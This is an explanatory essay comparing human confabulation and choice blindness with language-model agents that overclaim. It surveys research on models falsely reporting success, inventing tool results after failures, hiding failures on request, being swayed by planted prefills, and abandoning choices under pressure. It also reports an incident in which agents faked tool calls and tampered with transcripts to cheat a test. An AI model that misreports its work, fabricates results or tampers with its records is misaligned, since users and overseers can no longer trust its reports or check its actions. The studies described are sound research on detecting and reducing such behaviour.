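In OverclaimBench, no single line of the transcript shows that the review is incomplete. To discover this, the agent has to compare the list of files with its record of which ones it read. Experiments with failed tools show that reporting a problem is much easier when it is explicit in the transcript.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The model had to call the tool, which never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest, regardless of any intention behind it, if it gave a value anyway or blamed a made-up restriction, such as a policy against revealing balances. With a typical operator's prompt, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest.

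How often the model responded dishonestly depended almost entirely on how the tool reported the failure. When the tool's status was "error," as after a timeout, none of the responses was dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest responses was 45.3% if a placeholder for redacted text replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was garbled, and 3.5% if the output broke off before reaching it. The model did worse when something stood in the value's place than when the value was visibly missing, which was easier to recognise.

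The researchers then told the model to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. A required status makes the model carry out the comparison before it answers. It also gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering when a tool fails. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts the researchers examined had provided one. Because every tool in the experiment failed, the results do not show how often the model would write FAILED after a tool had worked.

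Language models sometimes report success even when their input plainly shows that a task failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which the failure was visible, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. The rate varied widely with how the user asked. Among the first three models tested, it was near zero when the user asked neutrally, expressed urgency or said what answer they expected. It reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and it was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure.

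The two studies are therefore more consistent than they appear from their headline figures. A model that receives a clear failure message and a neutral request nearly always reports the failure, but under pressure it may give a false report. Zhu and colleagues also tried a fixed format, with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. It cut false reports of success to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a general instruction to be transparent. But this experiment also had no tasks in which the tool had worked.

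### An answer written before the tool ran

Some fabricated results have a simpler cause in the scaffold. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined runs of 13 older models on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs contained a result that no tool had produced.

The models requested a tool by writing a line labelled as an action, and they ended the task by writing a line labelled as the final answer. The scaffold was supposed to run the tool in between, but nothing made a model stop writing after its request, so it could write a final answer in the same output. When an output contained both lines, the scaffold accepted the answer and ended the task without running the tool. A model might request the weather in London and then make up a plausible forecast.

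In 469 of the examined runs with commercial models, the scaffold carried out no tool calls. In 462 of these, the model wrote the action and the answer together. The rates therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B, a downloadable model, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this scaffold and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls.

These false reports look like the patients' claims to have moved, because both describe an intended action as a completed one. But the patients receive evidence that they failed to move, whereas these models finished writing before any evidence could arrive, so better judgement about evidence would not help. The scaffold should stop the model after a tool request, or reject any answer sent with the request. In an evaluation that looked only at final answers, this fault would look like a failure to notice contradicting evidence.

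### Reward for apparent success

If we set aside the scaffold fault, the agents in OverclaimBench resemble the patients in that their reports did not reflect the evidence available to them. However, nobody suggests that the agents have a damaged comparator, and there is another explanation for their behavior.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only a convincing final report, it may score a false claim of full review above an honest account of a partial one, and training would then reward apparent success. Smyth and colleagues point out that the difference between apparent and real success matters most on long, tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. The same result could arise even with a careful grader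 if the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, because training would never have distinguished doing the work from reporting it.

Smyth and colleagues did not test either version. They cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Still, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The training may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one.

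Reward explains where a tendency came from, but not what happens inside the agent when it writes the report. Training could have produced an agent that writes "I reviewed every file" out of habit and never compares the sentence with its transcript, which would be close to confabulation. It could also have produced one that notices that the transcript contradicts the sentence and deceives the reader by leaving this out of the report.

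Some false reports probably are deliberate. Many of those in the study by Zhu and colleagues are not confabulations, because the model hid a failure at the user's request. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, which are hard to explain as a failure to notice. The faked calls also mean that a check can safely rely on a transcript only if the agent cannot write to it.

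The results on failed tools give some support to the idea that agents fail to notice the contradicting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a bank balance only when the tool's status was "ok", but an agent that simply aimed to look successful would have as much reason to invent one after a timeout as after a redacted value. Training could also have produced this pattern, because a grader can easily spot an invented answer that follows an error message and may have penalised it. The finding also comes mainly from one model, although three others showed similar effects of the prompt.

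OverclaimBench establishes that the reports were false and that the evidence against them was on record, but it does not meet the other conditions for calling them confabulations. The researchers did not ask the agents again in neutral terms, vary the agents' incentives, or check their written reasoning for signs of intent. It would help to separate the explanations if the scaffold added a line, just before the agent writes its report, stating how many files the agent has not opened. If the misleading reports then nearly disappeared, most of the agents had probably failed to compare their claims with the record. If agents still claimed a full review after seeing that line, failure to notice could not explain it.

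## Recognising one's own choices and words

People can be wrong about a choice they made a few seconds earlier, and may give reasons for choosing an option they had rejected. Language model agents face the same risk when a user or a summary wrongly attributes a decision to them, or when someone else's words appear in their own turn. To reject the false version, a person or a model has to compare it with some trace of the original.

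### The face-swap experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs, for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

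Participants objected to only 13% of these swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, which summarises the experiment, reports that 70% were still undetected after it ended. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have been their reason. Others described the face they had chosen while looking at the other one. *The Psychologist* reported that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence, so a listener could not have told them apart.

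The researchers called the effect choice blindness, and later extended it from faces to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just stated.

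One possible explanation is that the false outcome overwrites the memory of the real choice. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested this with 88 people, who rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. The computer then showed them their ratings, with three of them changed by three points. Participants objected to 40.5% of the changes. Later, the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall their original ones.

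Participants gave the false rating only 2.7% of the time, and came within one point of their original rating 84.5% of the time. They recalled the original exactly in 42.7% of the cases where they had not objected to the false rating and 52.3% of those where they had, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that some may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering. Even so, most people who let a false rating pass could produce something close to the true one. They had the information they needed to object, but either did not compare the two ratings or did not mention the difference.

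### Noticing a swap without saying so

These experiments count a swap as missed if the participant says nothing about it. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the face experiment confirmed the effect, and that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 trials. In eight trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the researchers told the participants that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to pick out those pairs. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs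 of women's faces, as the 2005 study had.

| Share of swaps | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported at once, picked out afterwards, or both | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the first experiment, ten people reported none of the eight swaps at the time but later picked out an average of 6.7 of them. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that," then explained the choice anyway. Many of those who reported only some swaps had blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key or thought the computer had made a mistake.

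Someone who knowingly invents a reason is playing along, not confabulating. If most participants in earlier studies did this, choice blindness results would be better evidence about politeness and trust in experimenters than about self-knowledge.

The later test cannot prove that people noticed each swap when it happened. A participant who remembers which photograph the computer displayed, and still prefers the other one, can later infer the swap. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections before the researchers revealed them, so hindsight does not explain the whole result. Participants also rarely identified unswapped pairs as swapped. Their d', which combines hits and false alarms, was 2.73.

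For faces it was only 1.23, and about a third of the pairs that participants picked out were wrong. They also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported during the experiment, so the later test probably also missed swaps that they had noticed but not reported. It identified 29% of the unreported swaps of faces, compared with 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs.

The pupil measurements do not depend on memory. In both experiments, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap. With faces, pupils widened even for swaps that participants neither reported nor picked out later. With colour photographs, there were too few such trials to tell.

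Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants often noticed the swaps but stayed silent. Their interviews support this, but pupil widening alone does not, because a person's brain may register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. An earlier eye-tracking study found similar widening and attributed it to mental effort in people who had noticed nothing. For about a quarter of the swapped faces, pupil widening is the only sign that anything registered, so some of the choice blindness may be real.

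The number of swaps also affects how readily people report them. Participants reported more swaps as the experiment went on. Only 24% objected to the first swap of colour photographs, though 76% identified it later. People in the 2005 study saw only three swaps, and to report one they would have had to accuse the person in front of them of a trick. Participants also reported swaps more readily when they had been confident of their choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of false outcomes.

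### Doubt that does not become an objection

A person who does not fully notice a swap may still feel uneasy about it but not act on that unease. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 people films of minor crimes and asked them to identify the culprits from photographs. Two days later, the participants had to explain their decisions to an imaginary judge. For two of the four culprits, the researchers presented an outcome the participant had not chosen.

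Participants objected to 18.9% of these false outcomes at once and had detected 60.9% by the end of a questionnaire that told them about possible swaps. Yet the false outcomes had affected their judgement more than their objections suggest. Their average confidence in the decisions fell from 69% to 44% when the outcome was false, and from 71% to 66% when it was true.

Warning people that procedural errors can occur did not lead them to detect more swaps overall. People warned beforehand objected sooner than those warned afterwards, but not reliably sooner than those who were not warned. People given a general warning have a reason to be suspicious but have not been told what to compare.

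People can also reject an outcome they wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that participants confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to have raised this false alarm because they checked what their hand had done instead of what they had meant to choose.

### Telling models that they chose the other answer

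Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice blindness experiment with 50 people doing this kind of work. Each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. But for another 34.5% of the swaps, their reasons matched the answer they had really chosen, even though the page showed the other one. The reasons were too vague to match either answer for 35.5%, and clearly defended the swapped answer for only 21%. Nine people who objected to none of the swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Language models sorted most of the reasons, so the exact shares are less certain than the number of objections.

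Wu argues that noticing without saying so does not change the training data, because the company receives only the recorded preference. Similarly, if a model detects a false statement about its work but leaves it in the report, the user is no better off than if the model had not detected it.

Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose which answer was better and explained why. The next message treated the other answer as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear after being told it had preferred it.

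The nine models did much better than the people, but their task was easier because their original choice and reasons were still in the context. The people saw one answer on the page and had to remember the other. A fair comparison would either let people look back at their choices or remove the models' first reply from the context.

Wu repeated the test, this time removing only the reasons from the reply and leaving the letter of the chosen answer. Four models accepted the false choice significantly more often, most strikingly DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained nearly perfect, and one accepted the false choice less often.

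Wu concludes that some models match text instead of monitoring themselves. Matching a claim against the record is still a good way to catch false reports, and the models that did it reliably had a working check. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted what the experimenter said about half the time, even though the letter was still in its context and contradicted it. A summary of a long agent task may keep a decision and drop the reasons for it, which would leave the agent with a record as bare as that letter.

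Like people, models were more likely to accept a false choice when their original preference had been weak. The study measured weakness by whether the preference disagreed with a human judgement of the same pair.

In another condition, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this version, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. The message stated what the models had chosen, so they could give way without misremembering it. Some may have had good reason to reconsider, since people often disagree on these matters of judgement. But a model that corrects someone who calmly misstates its choice may still abandon that choice as soon as someone objects to it.

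### Words planted in a model's own turn

In all of Wu's tests, the model's real answer stayed in the context. A prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it, removes this protection. Developers use prefills to make a model start its answer in a certain format, and safety researchers use them to see how a model continues from a situation it would rarely reach by itself. Because the role label attributes the prefilled words to the model, the model cannot detect them by rereading the label. It has to judge from the words themselves or from traces of what it would have said.

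Besides testing whether models could name a concept injected into their thoughts, Lindsey tested whether they could recognise a word they hadn't chosen. He asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread." When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it had been an accident.

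Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but injected the internal pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the planted word appeared. The model tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Lindsey also injected the pattern for a different word, to control for the disturbance caused by any injection. Injecting the "bread" pattern after the planted word, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect.

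The model's verdict therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. This resembles comparing an intended movement with the actual one, which the stroke patients may be unable to do. The injection supplied a false intention that matched the word, so the comparison showed no mismatch. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. The effect peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

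### What the model compares the words with

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such an intention in the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." Across 50 answers to each request, the trained assistant mostly wrote about a few topics, while the same model before assistant training varied much more. The assistant's topic was largely set before it wrote its first word.

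The researchers then started some of the model's answers with a prefill on another topic, such as haggis, and asked the model whether someone had prefilled the beginning. A model stores intermediate results for each piece of text it reads. The researchers replaced the stored results for the open request with those from a request to describe haggis. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model's stored intention now matched the prefill.

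Before the replacement, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of between 56% and 99% across five topics. Afterwards, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The researchers could also make the model report a prefill that did not exist by letting it choose a topic freely and then replacing the stored results with ones for a different topic. This worked in all eight subject areas they tried, though the best moment for the replacement varied.

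The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model seems to make this comparison only when it has to answer the question, so an agent may never make it if nobody asks whether its words are its own.

As in the secret-choice experiments, the stored intention depends only on the text the model has read. It therefore reflects Llama's general tendency when given that request, not a memory of a decision. A random draw will sometimes produce an unlikely topic, and Llama might then wrongly disown its own answer. The experiments did not measure how often this happens.

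### How often models recognise a prefill

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a broader range of models and kinds of inserted text. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether the model would choose independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had supplied any of its words.

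Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text by mistake. A user could therefore believe it when it reported inserted text, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that the text was untouched. With the prompt that worked best, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models before they answered also raised detection, but caused more false alarms on untouched text.

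The researchers separately measured resistance, meaning whether a model returned to its usual preference despite the insertion. In the earlier-turn condition, Opus 4.5 resisted without flagging the insertion in 28% of cases and flagged it without resisting in 4%. With text inserted at the start of the answer, the model flagged the insertion without resisting in 28% of cases and resisted without flagging it in 12%. Across models, resistance and flagging were almost unrelated.

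A model may resist inserted text without reporting it because it has a stable preference, such as one for independent games, and returns to it whoever wrote the earlier text. This explanation is simpler than silent noticing, although the behaviour resembles what was seen in the choice blindness experiments. Consistent with this, resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference, while detection depended more on whether its style differed from the model's own. An insertion that imitated the model's style well could therefore escape detection even if the model disagreed with it.

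Models also do not reliably recognise planted text when it is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten downloadable models described such text as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Training improved the models' accuracy on one question about the text but not on a differently worded one.

### Misleading clues in agent transcripts

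Agent transcripts contain many more clues to authorship than short answers about games, but some of those clues are misleading. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix real software bugs, some by the same model and some by others, and asked whether the assistant's messages were their own. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own records from the others fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

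Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. An agent with this bias might disown its failed work, making its report less accurate even though it was trying to identify the author. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in this test, including most of its own successful attempts. It would have caught nearly every message it hadn't written, but with so many false alarms that its answers were useless.

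Opus 4.5 also noticed hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally added to messages from GPT-5.2. The model mentioned these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them. A model can therefore appear to recognise its own writing in a test when it has only recognised a formatting fault.

In another test, the earlier turns described seriously harmful actions, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that the model had written itself, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. A model that disowned all bad behaviour would score high on this test, and an agent with the same habit could deny real misconduct.

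To remove some of these clues, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, with either the original assistant turn or a replacement. The best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. As with the photographs, counting only spontaneous remarks would greatly underestimate what some of these models could detect when asked.

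### Disturbed predictions and innocent explanations

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 downloadable models each answer 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the," a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf," and the model had to continue from the altered text. Testing 101 substitutes on each question gave 10,100 trials per model.

Cetoli measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives low probability to a token:

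surprisal = −ln(probability of the token)

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of about 0.69, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprisal of about 2.30. After the substitutions, average surprisal over the next eight tokens rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. The share of answers that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46% across models. Fewer than 0.1% of all answers stated that a word had been substituted, and no model's share exceeded 1.3%.

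Models that did comment usually invented an innocent cause. Some called the word a typing error or a joke, and others blamed the user's question. After a program inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and explained, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.'" Like the man with the shovel, it made up an intention to explain an event whose cause it did not know.

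An absurd word makes the text after it harder to predict, whoever wrote the word, so the rise in surprisal does not show that the models had recognised the substitution without saying so. A larger rise also did not go with more frequent comments. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on an odd word in 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-14B had a much smaller rise and did so in 46%.

G. and Lindsey found a possible reason for this gap in Llama. Its internal signal of surprise affected how certain its next predictions were, but its explicit verdict on a prefill did not use that signal. The verdict stayed the same when they transferred only the part of the stored information that carried surprise, but changed when they transferred the rest. If other models work in the same way, surprise can disrupt what they write without leading them to report that someone has altered it.

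The test also made a correct report unusually difficult. The program kept replacing "the" while the model tried to explain the error, and between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. All the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so stronger ones might do better. A typing error may also be a reasonable first explanation for a model with no reason to expect interference, just as people suspected that they had pressed the wrong key. The models almost never reported interference unprompted, but Cetoli did not ask them afterwards whether someone had changed their words, so we don't know how many could have answered correctly.

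## Correction by other people and by other agents

When people miss an error in their own report, a listener may still catch it. HW's interviewer relied on a written record, while friends and colleagues mostly rely on what they happen to know. Several readers might also correct an agent's report, including the user, a second model that reviews the work, and a lead agent that receives a subagent's summary.

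### How listeners judge what they hear

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people could not depend on each other's word as much as they do without epistemic vigilance, their term for the mental processes that guard against misinformation. They compare this vigilance to how pedestrians on a crowded street trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where everyone is going, mostly without being aware of it.

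Part of this vigilance concerns the speaker. Listeners consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means to share that knowledge. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. The rest concerns what the speaker says. Suppose a listener believes Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him Gil is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so he must doubt either Lucy or his earlier belief.

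Many of these checks fail to catch confabulation. People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the liar is three years old, and a confabulating speaker is not lying. Comparing the story with background knowledge helps only if the listener knows something relevant. The radiologist whose patient claimed to be accompanying a friend knew nothing about the friend, so the story didn't conflict with anything he knew.

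Listeners also don't examine everything they hear. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, people read statements about the meaning of foreign words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe what they read by default. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father," the effect disappeared. If listeners mainly scrutinize claims that matter to them, they will probably pay little attention to whether a routine line such as "I reviewed every file" is true.

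### What groups correct and what they spread

People who witnessed the same event can correct each other from memory. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits* (Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 252 students, who studied lists of words from categories such as kitchen utensils. The lists left out the five most typical members of each category, which people tend to "remember" anyway. Some students then recalled the lists in pairs and others alone, and the researchers compared each pair's list with the combined lists of two students who had worked alone.

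Pairs wrote down 15% of the missing words, compared with 35% for the combined lists, and 52% of the real words, compared with 60%. Working together therefore reduced recall of the missing words by more than half and of the real words by about an eighth. The 35% exaggerates the benefit because a combined list includes every error that either person made. All the students later took a test alone and produced about a fifth of the missing words, so a pair is probably only a little more accurate than one person.

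The later test also showed that the discussion, which had kept errors out of the shared list, had not removed them from the students' memories. After a week, students who had worked in pairs made about as many errors as those who had worked alone, although they still remembered slightly more of the real words.

Discussion can also spread errors. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same event, so each saw some things the other did not. Of the witnesses who discussed the event, 71% later recalled something they had only heard about. In *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers*, Hope, Gabbert and Fraser put 300 armed officers through a staged crime. According to a summary of the results in *Writing Alone or Together* (Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen, 2018), almost half of the errors that an officer voiced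 in a team discussion reappeared in at least one teammate's statement, but none did when the officers had written their own accounts before the discussion.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a partner can correct a false claim only with evidence that bears on it. In the word-list study, both partners had seen the same words, so each had some basis for rejecting the other's errors. In the video study, a witness who heard about an unfamiliar detail had no memory that contradicted it.

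Vredeveldt and colleagues tested whether 86 Dutch police officers wrote more accurate joint reports if they first wrote individual ones. Pairs of officers had to arrest a man in a parked car in a training exercise, and the researchers checked their reports against video recordings. When pairs wrote a joint report straight away, 7.09% of its details were wrong, compared with 6.13% when officers wrote separately, so working together did not reduce errors. But when officers had first written their own reports and could consult them, only 3.85% of the details in the joint report were wrong. These officers were writing about the event for the second time, and the practice may account for part of the improvement.

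*Recounting a Common Experience* (Vredeveldt and van Koppen, 2018), a study of 75 pairs of witnesses, found that joint interviews removed errors. Telling the pairs to listen to each other and build on what the other said made no difference to their accuracy. The paper recommends interviewing witnesses separately first and then together.

Partners who think alike may be worse at correcting each other. *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory* cites a study in which groups of friends recalled more false items than groups of strangers. Its researchers attributed the difference to the friends' shared ways of thinking. The police study found no such difference in errors, but only 11 of its pairs were strangers. People also tend to be more confident in a group's memory than in an individual's, even when the group's memory is false.

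### Treating patients who resist contradiction

Confabulating patients often resist correction, and whether it works also depends on who gives it. Relatives can rarely produce conclusive evidence, and when they do, the patient may explain it away with a second confabulation, as HW did with the adoptions. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* suggests that patients may trust a therapist more than a relative, and that occasional correction can make the problem worse.

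In each of the trial's nine treatment sessions, held over three weeks, the patient learned 12 items, such as pictures, short news stories and facts about their own life. The patient recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later, and said where each had come from. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original material again. She also told the patient to think before answering and said that "not answering is better than guessing."

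All 20 patients had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten received the treatment and ten waited for three weeks. The researchers counted confabulations before and after, using new material and giving no feedback:

| Average number per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
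| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients nearly doubled their correct answers and left questions unanswered about as often as before, so they had become better at separating true memories from false ones rather than refusing to answer more often. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Before treatment, all 15 patients who eventually received it also acted on their confabulations in daily life, for example by trying to leave for work. Afterwards, relatives and therapists reported that only two still did, and only occasionally.

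There is much less evidence that the gains lasted. Three patients tested after three months averaged 14.7 confabulations, one tested after nine months had none, and one tested after 18 months had six. The published conclusion is that the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but only one patient was followed for that long.

The groups were also small, and the researchers assigned patients by order of arrival at first and later by whether they lived in the city of Granada, not at random. The therapist knew who was being treated, and the waiting patients did not receive the same amount of attention. Still, the groups differed greatly, and the waiting patients got worse, so spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain the difference.

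The human evidence suggests that correction by others requires three things. The corrector needs evidence that does not come from the speaker. The speaker has to accept good challenges and resist bad ones. And someone has to remember past errors, so that listeners know how much to trust the next report.

### How models respond to a challenge

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether language models change their answers when they should. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model usually was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers made up the other model, varying whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

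In some cases, they also hid the model's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx." This comparison is impossible with human participants, because people remember what they have just said. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small downloadable model. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when that answer was visible and no advice opposed it. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the model's own answer is not new evidence about the city.

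This tendency disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma had reason to do the reverse, because another model's answer might contain new information.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was not simply copying its earlier answer. But in about a quarter of cases it kept an error that appeared to be its own, even though it could do the task perfectly.

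The effect also persisted when the evidence was in the context. The researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer in only 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden. An agent that has written "all tests pass" may therefore stick to that statement even with the test results still in its context, though nobody tested this directly.

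When the other model disagreed, Gemma overreacted. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and the adviser is right with probability a, its confidence after opposing advice should be

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

For example, a model that is 80% confident and hears the opposite from an adviser with 70% accuracy should still be about 63% confident, and should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily when it could not see its first answer:

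| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed its answer to a two-way question when an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, disagreed with it, unless the model was at least 77% confident. Averaged over all levels of stated accuracy, opposing advice reduced the model's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice raised its confidence by about the right amount, so the model was not simply agreeing with any advice it received.

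Opposing advice changed 85.0% of the model's answers when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The model's tendency to keep an answer it can see therefore partly counteracts its overreaction to opposing advice, but neither tendency depends on whether the answer is right. Most models in the Wu study also gave up a choice when the experimenter merely said that the other answer was better.

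Kumaran and colleagues found both effects in GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep its own answers, but the researchers couldn't test it for overreaction because they had no access to the necessary probabilities. All of these models are now old, the questions required one-letter answers, and the adviser gave no evidence. A current agent that can reopen a log file before replying might do better. Researchers could test this by challenging an agent's true and false reports equally often and comparing how often it withdraws each.

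### What a second model can add

To correct an agent's report, a reviewing model needs evidence beyond what the agent wrote. If it reads only the final report, it can judge only whether the report is plausible, and overclaims usually sound plausible. A reviewer that reads the transcript could find that the agent never opened a particular file, but it may still miss an error in text it has read, as the model that approved the faulty proof did.

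Gemma no longer kept to an answer when it was attributed to another model, so a reviewer may be more likely than the original agent to reject a false statement. This might work even if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, as long as the report is labelled as someone else's.

However, another copy would share the agent's training and probably many of its blind spots, much as friends may share ways of thinking. If both tend to accept a certain kind of proof, the second is likely to miss the same error, so its approval adds little. Choosing a model from another company may help but does not guarantee independence, since all the models in OverclaimBench, whichever company made them, often produced misleading reports.

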